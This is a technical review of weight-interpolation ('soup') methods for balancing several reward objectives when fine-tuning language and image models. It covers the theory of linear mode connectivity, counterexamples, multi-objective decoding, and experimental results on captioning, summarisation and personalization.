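The experts that average 9 and 2, and 3 and 9, have lower averages of 2 and 3. The inequality guarantees the midpoint a lower average of only 2.5, but its intermediate step guarantees 5.5, which is higher than either expert's. Balanced users gain most when the experts have opposite weaknesses. If the experts instead average 9 and 8, and 3 and 7, the midpoint's guaranteed lower average is 6, and the user would do better with the first expert, whose lower average is 8.

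The guarantee fails for utilities that reward specialisation. A user who cares about the higher of the two averages gets 9 from either of the original experts, while connectivity guarantees only 6 from their midpoint, so this user can just choose an expert.

### Why per-answer utilities fall outside both arguments

Both hypotheses concern average proxy scores, which don't determine the average of a non-linear utility computed on each answer. Suppose one expert scores 6 and 4 on every answer, and the other scores 4 and 6. Their midpoint could score 10 and 0 on half the answers and 0 and 10 on the rest. It would then average 5 on both proxies, as connectivity requires. But if an answer's utility is the lower of its two scores, the average utility is 4 for either expert and 0 for the midpoint.

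The lottery's guarantee still holds for this kind of user. Each answer comes from one expert, so the lottery's average per-answer utility is the average of the experts' utilities, weighted by how often each is chosen. In this example it is 4. The same applies to a quality that no proxy measures, such as whether a child can follow a summary. On average, choosing experts at random can't do worse on that quality than the worst expert. The two hypotheses don't guarantee this for a soup, so the developer would need to assume or test connectivity for the unmeasured quality itself.

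### The proof for quadratic rewards

To justify the hypotheses, Rame and colleagues treat each reward as a quadratic function of the network's weights. Near a peak, a smooth function is approximately quadratic, so the assumption is reasonable if the experts stay close together. In the simplest case,

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Expert i's weights maximize reward i, which falls with the squared distance from those weights, equally in every direction. The curvature η_i > 0 determines how steeply the reward falls. These reward functions are concave in the weights, so connectivity follows.

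Lemma 2 shows that the model weights that maximize any weighted sum of the rewards are a soup, which is an interpolation of the weights that maximize each reward separately. Setting the gradient of μ₁R₁ + … + μ_N R_N to zero gives mixing coefficients proportional to μ_iη_i, where η_i is the curvature of reward i. These coefficients equal the reward weights μ_i only if all the curvatures are the same. If reward 1 has four times the curvature of reward 2, a user who weights the two rewards equally needs mixing coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2.

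Full coverage also holds in this simple case. Moving any weights that are not a soup to the nearest soup brings them closer to every expert, so every reward rises. Every model outside the soups is therefore dominated, and the best model for any increasing utility of the average rewards is a soup.

The same picture roughly shows when soups help with an unmeasured quality. If that quality is also quadratic, with equal curvature in every direction and a peak at some weights θ*, the best soup for it is the one nearest to θ*, and the loss grows with the squared distance between them. Training another expert on a new proxy enlarges the set of soups, so it can reduce this distance but never increase it. This gives some support to Rame and colleagues' suggestion to keep adding diverse proxy rewards, but we cannot tell from the existing proxies how large the distance is.

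### When parameters matter differently to each reward

Real rewards don't depend equally on every parameter. For two rewards, Lemma 3 gives each parameter j its own curvature η_ij:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − Σ_j η_ij d_ij²

where d_ij is the distance between parameter j and its value in expert i. A parameter that matters more to reward 1 should stay closer to expert 1. The ideal position of parameter j, as a fraction of the way from expert 1 to expert 2, is μ₂η_2j / (μ₁η_1j + μ₂η_2j). A soup must move every parameter by the same fraction, λ₂. Rame and colleagues identify this restriction as the reason why soups can fall short of the best model.

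Their bound depends on a number M. For each parameter, divide the larger of its two curvatures by the smaller, then take the largest ratio across all parameters. If M is 1, every parameter has the same curvature for both rewards. If M is 10, some parameter matters ten times as much to one reward as to the other, and no parameter is more lopsided than that. When each reward drops by the same amount Δ between its own expert and the other one, the bound is

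shortfall ≤ Δ · μ₁²μ₂²(M − 1)² / (μ₁μ₂(M − 1)² + M)

Let each expert score 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so that Δ is 1. At the midpoint, every parameter is half as far from expert 1 as expert 2 is. Squaring the distance leaves a quarter of the loss, so the midpoint scores 0.75 on each reward whatever the value of M. The lottery would score 0.5. For a user with equal reward weights, the bound gives these figures:

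| M | Best soup | Largest possible shortfall | Highest possible score for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| Without limit | 0.75 | approaches 0.25 | approaches 1 |

Two parameters are enough to reach the bound. Suppose reward 1 depends ten times as much on the first parameter as on the second, and reward 2 does the reverse. Moving the first parameter 1/11 of the way from expert 1 to expert 2, and the second 10/11 of the way, gives 0.917 on both rewards. A user who cares about the lower of the two averages therefore also loses 0.167 by choosing the best soup.

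As M grows without limit in this example, each reward comes to depend on only one of the parameters, so the two goals hardly conflict. A developer could take each parameter from the expert whose reward depends on it and score nearly 1 on both, whereas the soup averages the experts' values for every parameter and stays at 0.75. Rame and colleagues mention an existing merging method that gives parameters different coefficients, based on estimates of their curvature. Those estimates are hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

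The proof also assumes that the curvatures act on each parameter separately, or that one change of coordinates separates them for both rewards. It places each expert exactly at the peak of its reward, while actual training includes a KL penalty or stops early. The lemmas could apply to the penalised objectives instead, but only if those were quadratic.

Lemma 4 concerns the network's outputs rather than its rewards. If two experts' weights are very close, the output of the averaged network equals the average of the experts' outputs, apart from an error on the order of the squared distance between the weights. When the outputs are next-token probabilities, averaging them amounts to choosing an expert at random for each token. This helps explain why a soup behaves sensibly, but it can't prove connectivity. Under the quadratic assumption, the soup's advantage over the lottery is also proportional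 to the squared distance, so the lemma's error is of the same order as that advantage.

### A policy stored as a table

For one kind of policy, weight interpolation and weighted-sum training are exactly the same. Suppose the model's parameters are a table with one number, called a logit, for each pair of prompt and answer. To obtain probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits for a prompt and rescales them so that they add up to one. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the logits of expert i are

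θ_i(x, y) = θ_ref(x, y) + r_i(x, y)/β + c_i(x)

The term c_i(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so rescaling removes it. Averaging the experts gives

Σ_i λ_iθ_i(x, y) = θ_ref(x, y) + (λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λ_N r_N(x, y))/β + c(x)

These are the logits of a model trained on the weighted sum with μ = λ and the same β. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalent result for probabilities. The best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to the power of its reward weight.

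The equality holds only if all the experts have reached their optimum under the same penalty. If expert i was trained with penalty strength β_i, its reward's effective weight is proportional to λ_i/β_i, so an even mix of experts trained at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 gives the first reward a weight of two thirds. *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes Bone Soups, a variant that starts from experts trained on mixtures of rewards. In the table case, if one expert used reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other used 0.2 and 0.8, a coefficient of λ on the first expert gives the first reward an effective weight of 0.2 + 0.6λ.

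The table also shows how to change the penalty without retraining. The logarithmic user from the previous section needed reward weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with the penalty raised from β to 1.6β. A soup with coefficients of 0.125 and 0.5 on the two experts and 0.375 on the reference model gives exactly the policy for those settings. The standard recipe leaves out the reference model, so the developer has to add it.

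Tabular soups also fail where weighted sums do. In the earlier three-answer example, every soup of the two experts is therefore worse than the reference model for a user who needs both qualities in every answer.

The table also shows that connectivity and coverage are separate properties. Suppose there are two answers, one scoring 1 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, and the other scoring 0 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.1. With mixing coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, the soup averages 0.881 and 0.119 on the two proxies, while the lottery averages 0.600 and 0.400. Connectivity fails on the second proxy, but this soup is the best model for a user with reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4 under that penalty. A failed connectivity test may therefore mean only that the scores change quickly as λ moves, not that the soup is bad.

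### A network whose best compromise is not a soup

Language models do not store a separate number for every possible answer. Their parameters are spread across many layers, and averaging two networks affects all the layers at once. Shi and colleagues use this fact to disprove the claim that, for every weighted sum of rewards, some weighted average of the networks gives the best policy.

Their construction for the KL penalty has three possible answers and three proxies. Proxy i scores 1 for answer i and 0 for the others. The reference model gives each answer one third of the time, and β is 1. The network multiplies a constant input of 1 by three first-layer weights, replaces any negative results with zero, and multiplies the resulting vector by a three-by-three matrix to produce one logit per answer. Expert i has a single 1 in both its first layer and its matrix, placed so that answer i has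 a logit of 1 and the other answers have 0.

In the soup, averaging multiplies both the relevant first-layer weight and the relevant matrix entry by λ_i, so answer i has a logit of λ_i² instead of the λ_i that a table would give. For example, when λ_i is 1/2, the logit is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

For a user with reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some number t. To match it, the mixing coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. Even when t is zero, the square roots add up to about 1.39, but mixing coefficients must add up to 1, so no soup is optimal for this user.

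The loss in this example is small. The best policy scores 0.370 on the penalised objective, the best soup about 0.366, and the reference model 0.333, so the soup achieves about 88% of the possible improvement over the reference model. The theorem shows that the hypothesis fails for some networks, but it does not establish how often this happens in large models or how large the resulting loss is.

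Every soup in the counterexample is on the Pareto front of the three penalised objectives, although *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the example as evidence that merged models fail to be Pareto-optimal. Adding (1 − λ₁² − λ₂² − λ₃²)/3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The shifted logits are non-negative and sum to one, so they are reward weights for which the soup is exactly optimal. The soups do not cover the whole front, though, and none is optimal for a user who gives zero weight to exactly one proxy.

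Shi and colleagues also argue that interpolation can fail because networks that behave identically can have different weights. An attention layer determines which earlier words matter by multiplying two sets of numbers, queries and keys. Reversing the sign of both matrices that produce them leaves the product unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. But if one expert's signs are reversed and the other's are not, averaging can bring both matrices close to zero, and the layer loses much of its ability to pick out words. The researchers tested this with two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. Interpolation performed comparably to combining the models' predictions, but noticeably worse once the researchers reversed the signs in the last two layers of one expert.

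The experiment shows that no guarantee can rest on the experts' behaviour alone, because whether connectivity holds depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights each expert has. It doesn't show that soups usually fail this way, since ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse whole matrices.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) gives some idea of the gap in a language model. It compares interpolated models with models trained directly at each target weight, using data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Across reward and cost together, interpolated models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.14, against 1.69 for models chosen from a finely spaced trained set. Interpolation was not always the closest, and at a target weight of 0.9 its reward fell well short of the directly trained model's. The results come from a single training seed and fit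 the paper's description of merging as a heuristic that does not optimise for the target weight.

### Combining predictions instead of weights

Shi and colleagues propose multi-objective decoding, which avoids the problem of averaging layers by running all the experts side by side. At each step, the method raises each expert's probability for a candidate token to the power of its reward weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product. This is the same as adding up the experts' logits with those weights. The experts need to share only a tokenizer, the rule for splitting text into tokens, whereas soups need experts with the same architecture and starting point. But the operator must keep every expert in memory. In their tests, the method usually scored higher than soups.

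If training changed only each expert's final linear layer, interpolation and this decoding rule combine the logits identically. Otherwise, decoding is closer to the table result. Like that result, it aims at the best policy for a weighted sum, so it has the same limits for non-linear users. It also picks the top token instead of sampling, so each prompt gets one fixed answer.

Without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the experts can work reliably. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four answers and no penalty. On the two proxies, the first answer scores 1 and −1, and the second scores −1 and 1. One of the other two scores 0.5 on both proxies, and the other scores 0 on both. Each expert always gives the answer that scores highest on its own proxy, so the experts are the same whichever of the last two answers scores 0.5. A user with equal reward weights wants that answer, but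 it can't be identified from the experts alone. A KL penalty solves this in principle, because an optimal expert's probability for each answer then reflects the answer's score, provided the reference model can produce that answer.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that mixing logits still cannot recover a balanced answer that the experts seldom give. In its example, one policy favours the safest response and the other the most direct one, and the balanced response stays unlikely at every mix. The outcome depends on how much probability each expert gives the other's top answer. Suppose each expert gives its own top answer a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two answers 0.01. An even mix then gives the balanced answer about 0.05. But if each expert gives the balanced answer 0.0199 and the other's top answer 0.0001, the even mix gives the balanced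 answer about 0.50, which makes it the most likely answer even though neither expert gives it often.

These small probabilities have to be accurate. In Theorem 4, Shi and colleagues assume that each expert's log-probabilities are all within L of their optimal values, and that the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, actual or optimal, is at most C. The combined policy is then within 2·exp(C)·L of the best one, measured by KL divergence. With C = 0.5 and L = 0.1 the bound is 0.33, but with C = 4 it is 10.9, too large to be informative. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for experts that stay close to the reference model.

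Working one token at a time adds another error. Suppose an answer can open with either of two words, and both experts choose each opening half the time. After the first opening, one expert gives the two possible endings probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other reverses them. After the second opening, the experts agree. For a user with equal reward weights, the best policy uses the first opening only about 17% of the time, because its endings suit one reward or the other but not both. Mixing the next-token logits uses it 50% of the time, because the experts' probabilities for the opening word are the same whether or not they disagree later. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that token-level decoding may degrade performance, and that their analysis mostly treats policies as tables, ignoring the errors a real network makes in representing them.

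## What did the original experiments find for goals the models were not trained on?

In the 2023 image-captioning experiments, soups of two experts scored higher than either expert on metrics that neither had trained on. Models trained on weighted sums of the same two rewards showed a similar pattern, so the benefit seems to come from balancing the rewards rather than from averaging networks. But the captioning metrics resemble one another, and none of the experiments tested a user who needs a minimum score or who cares about the worse of two qualities. In later studies that used people or stronger language models as judges, soups improved on the starting model, but training on all the goals together usually did as well or better.

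### The captioning test

Rame and colleagues further trained a strong captioning network on COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. The rewards were standard formulas that compare a generated caption with the human ones. BLEU1 mainly measures precision, the share of generated words that also appear in a human caption, and penalises captions that are too short. ROUGE puts more emphasis on recall, or how much of the human caption the generated one recovers.

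Suppose a person wrote "a brown dog runs along the beach". All three words of "a dog runs" match, but they include only three of the person's seven words. "A brown dog runs on the sandy beach by the sea" includes six of the seven, but only six of its eleven words match. The two rewards can therefore conflict, and training on BLEU1 alone lowered the network's ROUGE score.

The researchers trained one expert on each reward and then raised λ, here the coefficient on the ROUGE expert, from 0 to 1. They scored each soup on the two training rewards and on several other metrics. BLEU2 and BLEU4 count matching sequences of up to two and four words, METEOR accepts synonyms as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare across captions. None of these is a weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE.

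On the training rewards, scores moved steadily from one expert's level to the other's, linearly for BLEU1 and quadratically for ROUGE. On metrics the models were not trained on, the curves were concave, and intermediate soups outperformed both experts. The best λ depended on how similar the metric was to each training reward. For example, BLEU2 scores were highest at small values of λ, close to the BLEU1 expert. The same dependence appeared when the researchers replaced ROUGE with other rewards.

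The quadratic model from the previous section predicts this pattern, because a soup's loss on a new metric grows with the squared distance between its coefficient and the best one, λ*. If λ* is 0.5, both experts fall short by 0.25 units. If λ* is 0.2, the BLEU1 expert falls short by only 0.04 and the ROUGE expert by 0.64. The gain over the better expert is therefore largest for a metric that resembles both rewards about equally. It is small for a metric that is almost the same as one reward, and it disappears if λ* lies beyond one of the experts.

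Rame and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on weighted sums of BLEU1 and ROUGE, varying μ instead of λ, and found similar curves. So training on a weighted sum can help a user even when no weighted sum matches their goal, as long as some intermediate weighting gives a model that suits them better than training on either reward alone.

The plots put each metric on a scale where 1 is the starting network's score before this training and 0 is the worst model's score. A soup can beat both experts and still be worse than the starting network. This could happen because training on METEOR lowered the scores on the other metrics. The starting network had already been trained on CIDEr, and a second round of CIDEr training did not improve any metric, including CIDEr. A developer should therefore compare every soup with the starting network as well as with the experts.

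The largest captioning soup was an equal average of five networks, with one expert each for BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE and METEOR, and the starting network as the CIDEr expert. This soup beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr. The researchers also averaged smaller groups and scored them on all five metrics, including metrics that no network in the group had been trained on. Each added expert extended the range of metrics on which the average did well. This result supports their advice to keep adding proxy rewards, but it is weaker evidence about unmeasured goals, since adding an expert for a metric makes that metric a training reward.

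### Why choosing experts at random could not do this

As with the lottery in the previous section, choosing an expert at random for each photograph gives an average score between the two experts' averages on any quality judged one caption at a time. A soup that scores above both experts must therefore write different captions rather than a mix of theirs.

BLEU2 and BLEU4 are partial exceptions. In their standard form, they pool matches over the whole test set and take the geometric mean of the precision at each sequence length. Suppose one expert's precision is 0.8 for single words and 0.45 for pairs, and the other's is 0.6 for both. Each expert's geometric mean is 0.6. If half the captions come from each expert and all are the same length, the pooled precisions are 0.7 and 0.525, and their geometric mean is 0.606. Choosing between the experts at random can therefore score slightly higher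 than either one on these metrics. CIDEr is a plain average over captions, so the argument holds exactly for it.

In one example from Rame and colleagues, the models summarised a news story about mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness expert's summary included the killings and the no-go zones declared by the United Nations and the US embassy. The factuality expert's summary included only violence, panic and death. Summaries from soups with λ between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the number of people the mobs had killed, nine, which neither expert's summary included.

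Combining two experts' predictions at every word can have this effect, because each word chosen changes what is likely to follow. In the captioning task, averaging the experts' predictions worked even better than averaging their weights, although it doubled the computation needed to run the model. This fits the researchers' explanation that weight interpolation works because it approximates combining predictions.

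### Compromise or reduced noise?

Averaging networks can also help when they were trained on the same reward. Two such training runs end at somewhat different weights if, for example, they see the data in a different order. Averaging the weights cancels some of these random differences and often gives a more reliable model. A soup could therefore beat both of its experts without striking a better balance between their rewards.

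To separate the effect of reducing variance from the effect of combining different rewards, Rame and colleagues trained two BLEU1 experts and two ROUGE experts with different random seeds. Averaging two experts trained on the same reward mainly reduced variance and reached only a small part of the front, and reaching the rest required experts trained on different rewards. The two benefits could add up when they first averaged each same-reward pair and then interpolated between the two averages.

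That experiment measured only BLEU1 and ROUGE. Comparing a BLEU1–ROUGE soup with a soup of two BLEU1 experts on a metric such as CIDEr would separate the effects for an unfamiliar goal. The weighted-sum models provide partial evidence, since each came from a single training run with no averaging, yet their curves on the unfamiliar metrics looked much like the soups'. Averaging may add to a soup's gain by reducing noise, but that probably isn't the main cause.

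### Summaries and generated images

In the LLaMA-7B summarisation experiments, Rame and colleagues compared soups of the completeness and factuality experts with a series of models trained on weighted sums. They measured hypervolume, defined here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, soups were about 8% worse than weighted-sum training (0.367 against 0.340). On Reddit posts, soups were about 1% better (1.176 against 1.186). The paper gives no error margins for these figures.

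Hypervolume covers only the training rewards, so these results matter most for users whose utility is a function of average rewards, such as the lower of average completeness and average factuality.

The summarisation experiments give less evidence about qualities outside training. The researchers measured perplexity, a rough check on fluency that is low when another language model predicts the text well. The soups' perplexity fell between the experts' values. Interpolation therefore didn't damage fluency, but unlike in captioning, it didn't improve on both experts.

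For image generation, the researchers used a model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic reward models. "Ava" was trained on 250,000 rated images, and "cafe" on 3,500 real-life and anime images. The starting model generated 10,000 images. For each reward, the researchers discarded the lower-scoring half and trained the model on the rest, giving more weight to higher-scoring images.

Training on ava also raised the cafe score, while the cafe expert did poorly on ava. Even so, soups that gave the cafe expert a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 beat the ava expert on both rewards. No soup could have beaten the ava expert on ava if that expert had already maximized the reward. It had trained for only one round, on images from the original model, so it probably could have improved further. The cafe expert may have supplied a useful change, or averaging may have reduced noise. Testing a soup of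 two ava experts would help to distinguish these explanations. The soups also beat weighted-sum training on these two rewards, but weighted-sum training did better when the researchers added a third, very different reward.

### How far the captioning result reaches

All the captioning metrics compare a caption with the same human-written captions, mostly by counting shared words, so an improvement on two of them is likely to carry over to a third. This makes captioning a favourable test for goals the models were not trained on. A blind person who relies on captions may care most about whether they mention a hazard, and a caption can match most of the human wording but leave the hazard out.

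The metrics also represent mainly one kind of non-linear preference, in which the user values a quality that no proxy measures. METEOR, for example, gives credit for synonyms. Success on METEOR therefore doesn't show that soups help someone who requires each caption to reach a minimum score on both BLEU1 and ROUGE.

Among the 2023 experiments, the task that came closest to requiring good performance on every goal at once was locating objects from written descriptions. Rame and colleagues trained separate experts for small, medium and large objects. Training for small objects made the network worse at finding large ones. Averaging the three experts' weights equally only restored the starting network's accuracy, and weighted-sum training did about as well. Someone who needed the network to work well at every size would have gained little from either method.

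The captioning results also depend on the user being able to measure the new goal well enough to choose λ. That is easy for METEOR, which is a formula, but a goal such as usefulness to blind people would require human judgements of several soups. The best λ may also vary between prompts. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) compares the usual method, which sets λ equal to the user's reward weights, with an oracle that tries many values and picks the best for each prompt. For a user with weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 on three rewards, the oracle raised utility by 7.3% on an assistant task and 19.2% on a summarisation task. The gain in a deployed system should be smaller, because the oracle picks λ after the outputs are scored, and taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain.

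Reward model scores can also be misleading. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* trained models for helpfulness together with honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. A reward model scored every trained model below the starting model on the second goal, which suggested that the goals conflicted. But many answers were long and repetitive, with average lengths of up to about 970 words. Limiting repetition when generating new answers from the same models cut the average length by 59% and raised the scores on both goals by 0.10 to 0.15. The apparent conflict was therefore at least partly due to how the models generated text. The paper calls for an independent evaluator to settle the question.

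### People and stronger models as judges

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested soups with human judges. They defined three pairs of opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. Each simulated user had one preference from each pair, giving eight combinations. Starting from Tulu-7B, a language model trained to follow instructions, the researchers trained one expert per preference and averaged the weights of the three experts that matched each user.

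The main comparison was with a single model trained on the average of the three matching rewards, with the user's preferences written into each prompt. GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared answers from both methods and four others. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Soup of three experts | 55.2% | 55.3% |
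| Joint training with preferences in the prompt | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Starting model with no preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.6% | 46.7% |

In direct comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the joint model 86 times and the soup 67 times, with 87 ties. GPT-4 preferred the soup 174 times and the joint model 154 times. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time for the crowdworkers and 29% for GPT-4, so neither result establishes a winner. Several other human win rates in the main results also don't match the counts in the paper's appendix. The soup's clearest advantage was that new styles were easier to add. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two new experts for the soups but had to retrain the joint model on 16 combinations. Excluding ties, GPT-4 then preferred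 the soups in 59% of comparisons.

The scoring worked like a majority vote. For each of the three preferences, an answer earned 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the answer with a positive total won. An answer could therefore win by being simpler and friendlier even if it was far too long, which would not satisfy a user who needs all three qualities at once.

Jang and colleagues also tested the soups on general helpfulness, which they were not trained for, by asking GPT-4 which answer was generally better. The model trained on general preferences did best, as expected, and the soups scored about the same as the starting model. Training for difficulty, length and tone therefore did little for general helpfulness, unlike in captioning, where the new metrics closely resembled the training rewards.

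Later comparisons have favoured joint training more clearly. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares several methods, including a soup, on mathematics, tutoring and human values. Its own method, which trains one network with a separate output head for each goal, gave the most balanced results.

Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, tested empathy and safety in replies to 600 mental-health questions. They built 50 patient profiles from a survey of people with recent mental-health disorders. GPT-5 played each patient and compared replies from two models at a time, and the majority vote decided the winner. On average across opponents, the soup won 52.5% of comparisons on empathy and 58.4% on safety. A model trained on a weighted combination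 of both goals won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. An expert trained only on empathy won 93.6% on empathy but 47.8% on safety.

The jointly trained model ranks first by the lower of its two win rates, followed by the soup and then the empathy expert. The win rates depend on which models were compared, and because they are averages over many questions, they don't show how often a single reply was both empathetic and safe. The comparison also had no expert trained only on safety, so it can't show whether the soup's lower win rate was higher than those of both experts. In a separate blinded study, clinicians preferred a model jointly trained on more goals to the starting model, but they did not evaluate the soup.

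## When does weight interpolation lose its benefit?

Weight interpolation works less well when the rewards strongly oppose each other, when training moves the experts' weights far apart, or when an expert does very badly on the other experts' rewards. Even in favourable cases, the best compromise may not be an interpolation of the experts' weights. The experiments measured average proxy rewards, usually for users with fixed reward weights. Claims about users who have a minimum requirement, or who care about the worse of two qualities, are mostly inferences from those averages.

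### Rewards that pull against each other

In the 2023 experiments, weight interpolation failed most clearly in image generation, when Rame and colleagues added a third reward, "nsfw", to the two aesthetic ones. This reward estimates how likely an image is to be safe by measuring its similarity to a set of unsafe words. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so the reward conflicted with image quality. With all three rewards, training on their weighted sum scored higher than weight interpolation, although interpolation had done better on the two aesthetic rewards alone.

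The captioning experiments showed a similar pattern. For BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are fairly similar, the soups' front lay clearly above the weighted-sum front. For BLEU1 and ROUGE, which are less alike, the two methods had the same hypervolume (0.140). For BLEU1 and METEOR, weighted-sum training did better. Rame and colleagues conclude that soups gain more over weighted-sum training when the rewards are more similar.

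A milder case comes from a simulated running robot. One expert's reward was the robot's speed, and the other's was speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. The equal-weight sum of these rewards is speed minus half the penalty. Training directly on that sum gave a result slightly beyond the soups' front.

Conflict between rewards isn't enough to cause these failures. For a policy stored as a table, soups match weighted-sum training exactly, even if one reward is the negative of the other, so the problem must come from how a network stores what it learns. Rame and colleagues suggest two possible causes, neither confirmed by measurement. Opposed rewards may push the experts' weights further apart, which could break linear mode connectivity. Such rewards probably also differ more in curvature, which loosens the paper's bound on the soup's shortfall.

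Users who want balance stand to gain the most from connectivity when the experts have opposite weaknesses, but the opposed rewards that produce such experts also make connectivity less certain.

For opposed rewards, Rame and colleagues propose training one model on the sum of all the rewards, using it as the starting point for the experts, and then averaging the experts' weights. The experts would then start from a compromise and might not need to move as far. A higher nsfw score would still not guarantee a better result for the user, since a model can raise the score by making worse images.

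### How far apart can the experts move?

Longer training gives the experts' weights more time to diverge. To test whether this harms the soups, Rame and colleagues doubled the number of passes through the training data, from two to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The soups still performed well. They concluded that connectivity requires only a shared pre-trained start.

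That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The summarisation experts trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights, and a KL penalty held them near the reference model. Both limit how far an expert can move. The captioning experts usually kept the image-processing layers fixed, although soups also worked in a separate test that trained every layer. Interpolation also worked for Rame and colleagues' running robot, but it failed for the other simulated runner, in *LEMUR*, even though its two policies had the same initial weights and learned from similar teachers. The result of doubling a short run is therefore little evidence about a run a hundred times longer, especially one with a weak penalty or none.

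Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, propose merging the experts repeatedly during training. Each expert trains on its own reward for m steps. The method then averages the experts' weights, and every expert continues from the average. If m equals the total number of steps, T, the experts merge only once and the result is an ordinary soup. If m is 1, the method is the same as weighted-sum training, because for plain gradient descent

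Σ w_i(θ − η∇L_i(θ)) = θ − η∇(Σ w_i L_i(θ))

Here L_i is the loss for objective i, w_i is its weight, and η is the step size. Averaging one step from each expert gives the same model parameters as one step on the weighted sum of the losses.

Ghari and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the merged model falls short of the best one. If every expert trains at every step, one term in the bound is proportional to (m − 1)²/(γ + T), where γ = max(m, c) − 1 for a constant c. With a fixed m, this term shrinks as training continues. For an ordinary soup, m grows with T, so the term eventually grows roughly in proportion to the length of training.

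This is a theoretical reason to worry about long independent runs, but it doesn't show that they must fail. The proof assumes that the losses are strongly convex in the network weights, which is false for real language models. The bound can also be very loose. If the rewards are quadratic with equal curvature in every direction, the right soup is optimal no matter how long the experts train. Another term in the bound grows with the conflict between the objectives. This term appears for every m, so conflict weakens the guarantee for weighted-sum training too.

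### Merging during training

Ghari and colleagues tested their method on three tasks: generating small molecules with desirable energy properties, DNA sequences active in three cell types, and summaries of Reddit posts. Each task had three equally weighted rewards. They merged the experts every 4 steps out of 100 for molecules, every 8 out of 200 for DNA, and every 40 out of 160 for summaries.

The table gives the mean and the lowest of the three average rewards. The balance score is the mean of each output's three rewards divided by their standard deviation, averaged over outputs. A higher score means the rewards for each output are more even relative to their mean.

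| Task | Method | Mean of the three averages | Lowest of the three averages | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Iterative merging | 1.402 | 0.951 | 3.59 |
| Molecules | Ordinary soup | 1.306 | 0.959 | 4.27 |
| Molecules | Weighted-sum training | 1.291 | 0.936 | 4.19 |
| DNA | Iterative merging | 0.593 | 0.303 | 3.83 |
| DNA | Ordinary soup | 0.567 | 0.306 | 3.82 |
| DNA | Weighted-sum training | 0.567 | 0.272 | 3.14 |
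| Summaries | Iterative merging | 0.573 | 0.440 | 4.91 |
| Summaries | Ordinary soup | 0.561 | 0.430 | 4.59 |
| Summaries | Weighted-sum training | 0.539 | 0.386 | 4.55 |

Iterative merging has the highest mean on every task, beating the soup by about 7%, 5% and 2%. But on molecules and DNA, the soup's lowest of the three averages is slightly higher, so a user who cares about the lowest average gains nothing from iterative merging. For molecules, the whole improvement came from the two properties that already scored well.

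On DNA, this user would prefer a fourth method, Rewards-in-Context, which uses supervised training and puts reward scores in the prompt. Its lowest average was 0.422, compared with 0.306 for the soup, although its mean was slightly below that of iterative merging. These comparisons depend on the common scale used for the rewards, which was set using statistics from the training data.

For molecules and DNA, the averages include only outputs that no other output from the same model dominates. Such averages are useful to a chemist who needs a few excellent candidates, but less useful for judging a chat model's typical answer.

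The balance score is also a poor substitute for a per-answer utility. An output with rewards of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 gets a balance score almost eight times that of an output with 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, even though the second is better on all three. The low balance score for molecules therefore doesn't prove that iterative merging harmed users who need every property at once. To find out, we would need to know how many molecules met all the requirements.

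### Compromises that no soup reaches

Some good compromises lie outside the set of soups even when connectivity holds. In the BLEU1–ROUGE experiment, Rame and colleagues trained a third model on the equal-weight sum, and interpolating between it and the experts gave a better front than the original soups. They accept that this shows a limit of their coverage hypothesis, and suggest that adding a few weighted-sum models could help when two experts are too far apart.

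A model trained on the equal-weight sum fills in the middle of the front. Users who care almost entirely about one reward have little need for this model, since the expert trained on that reward already serves them well. Users who want balance are more likely to need it, so a gap in the middle can be worse for them than a test averaged over all reward weights would suggest.

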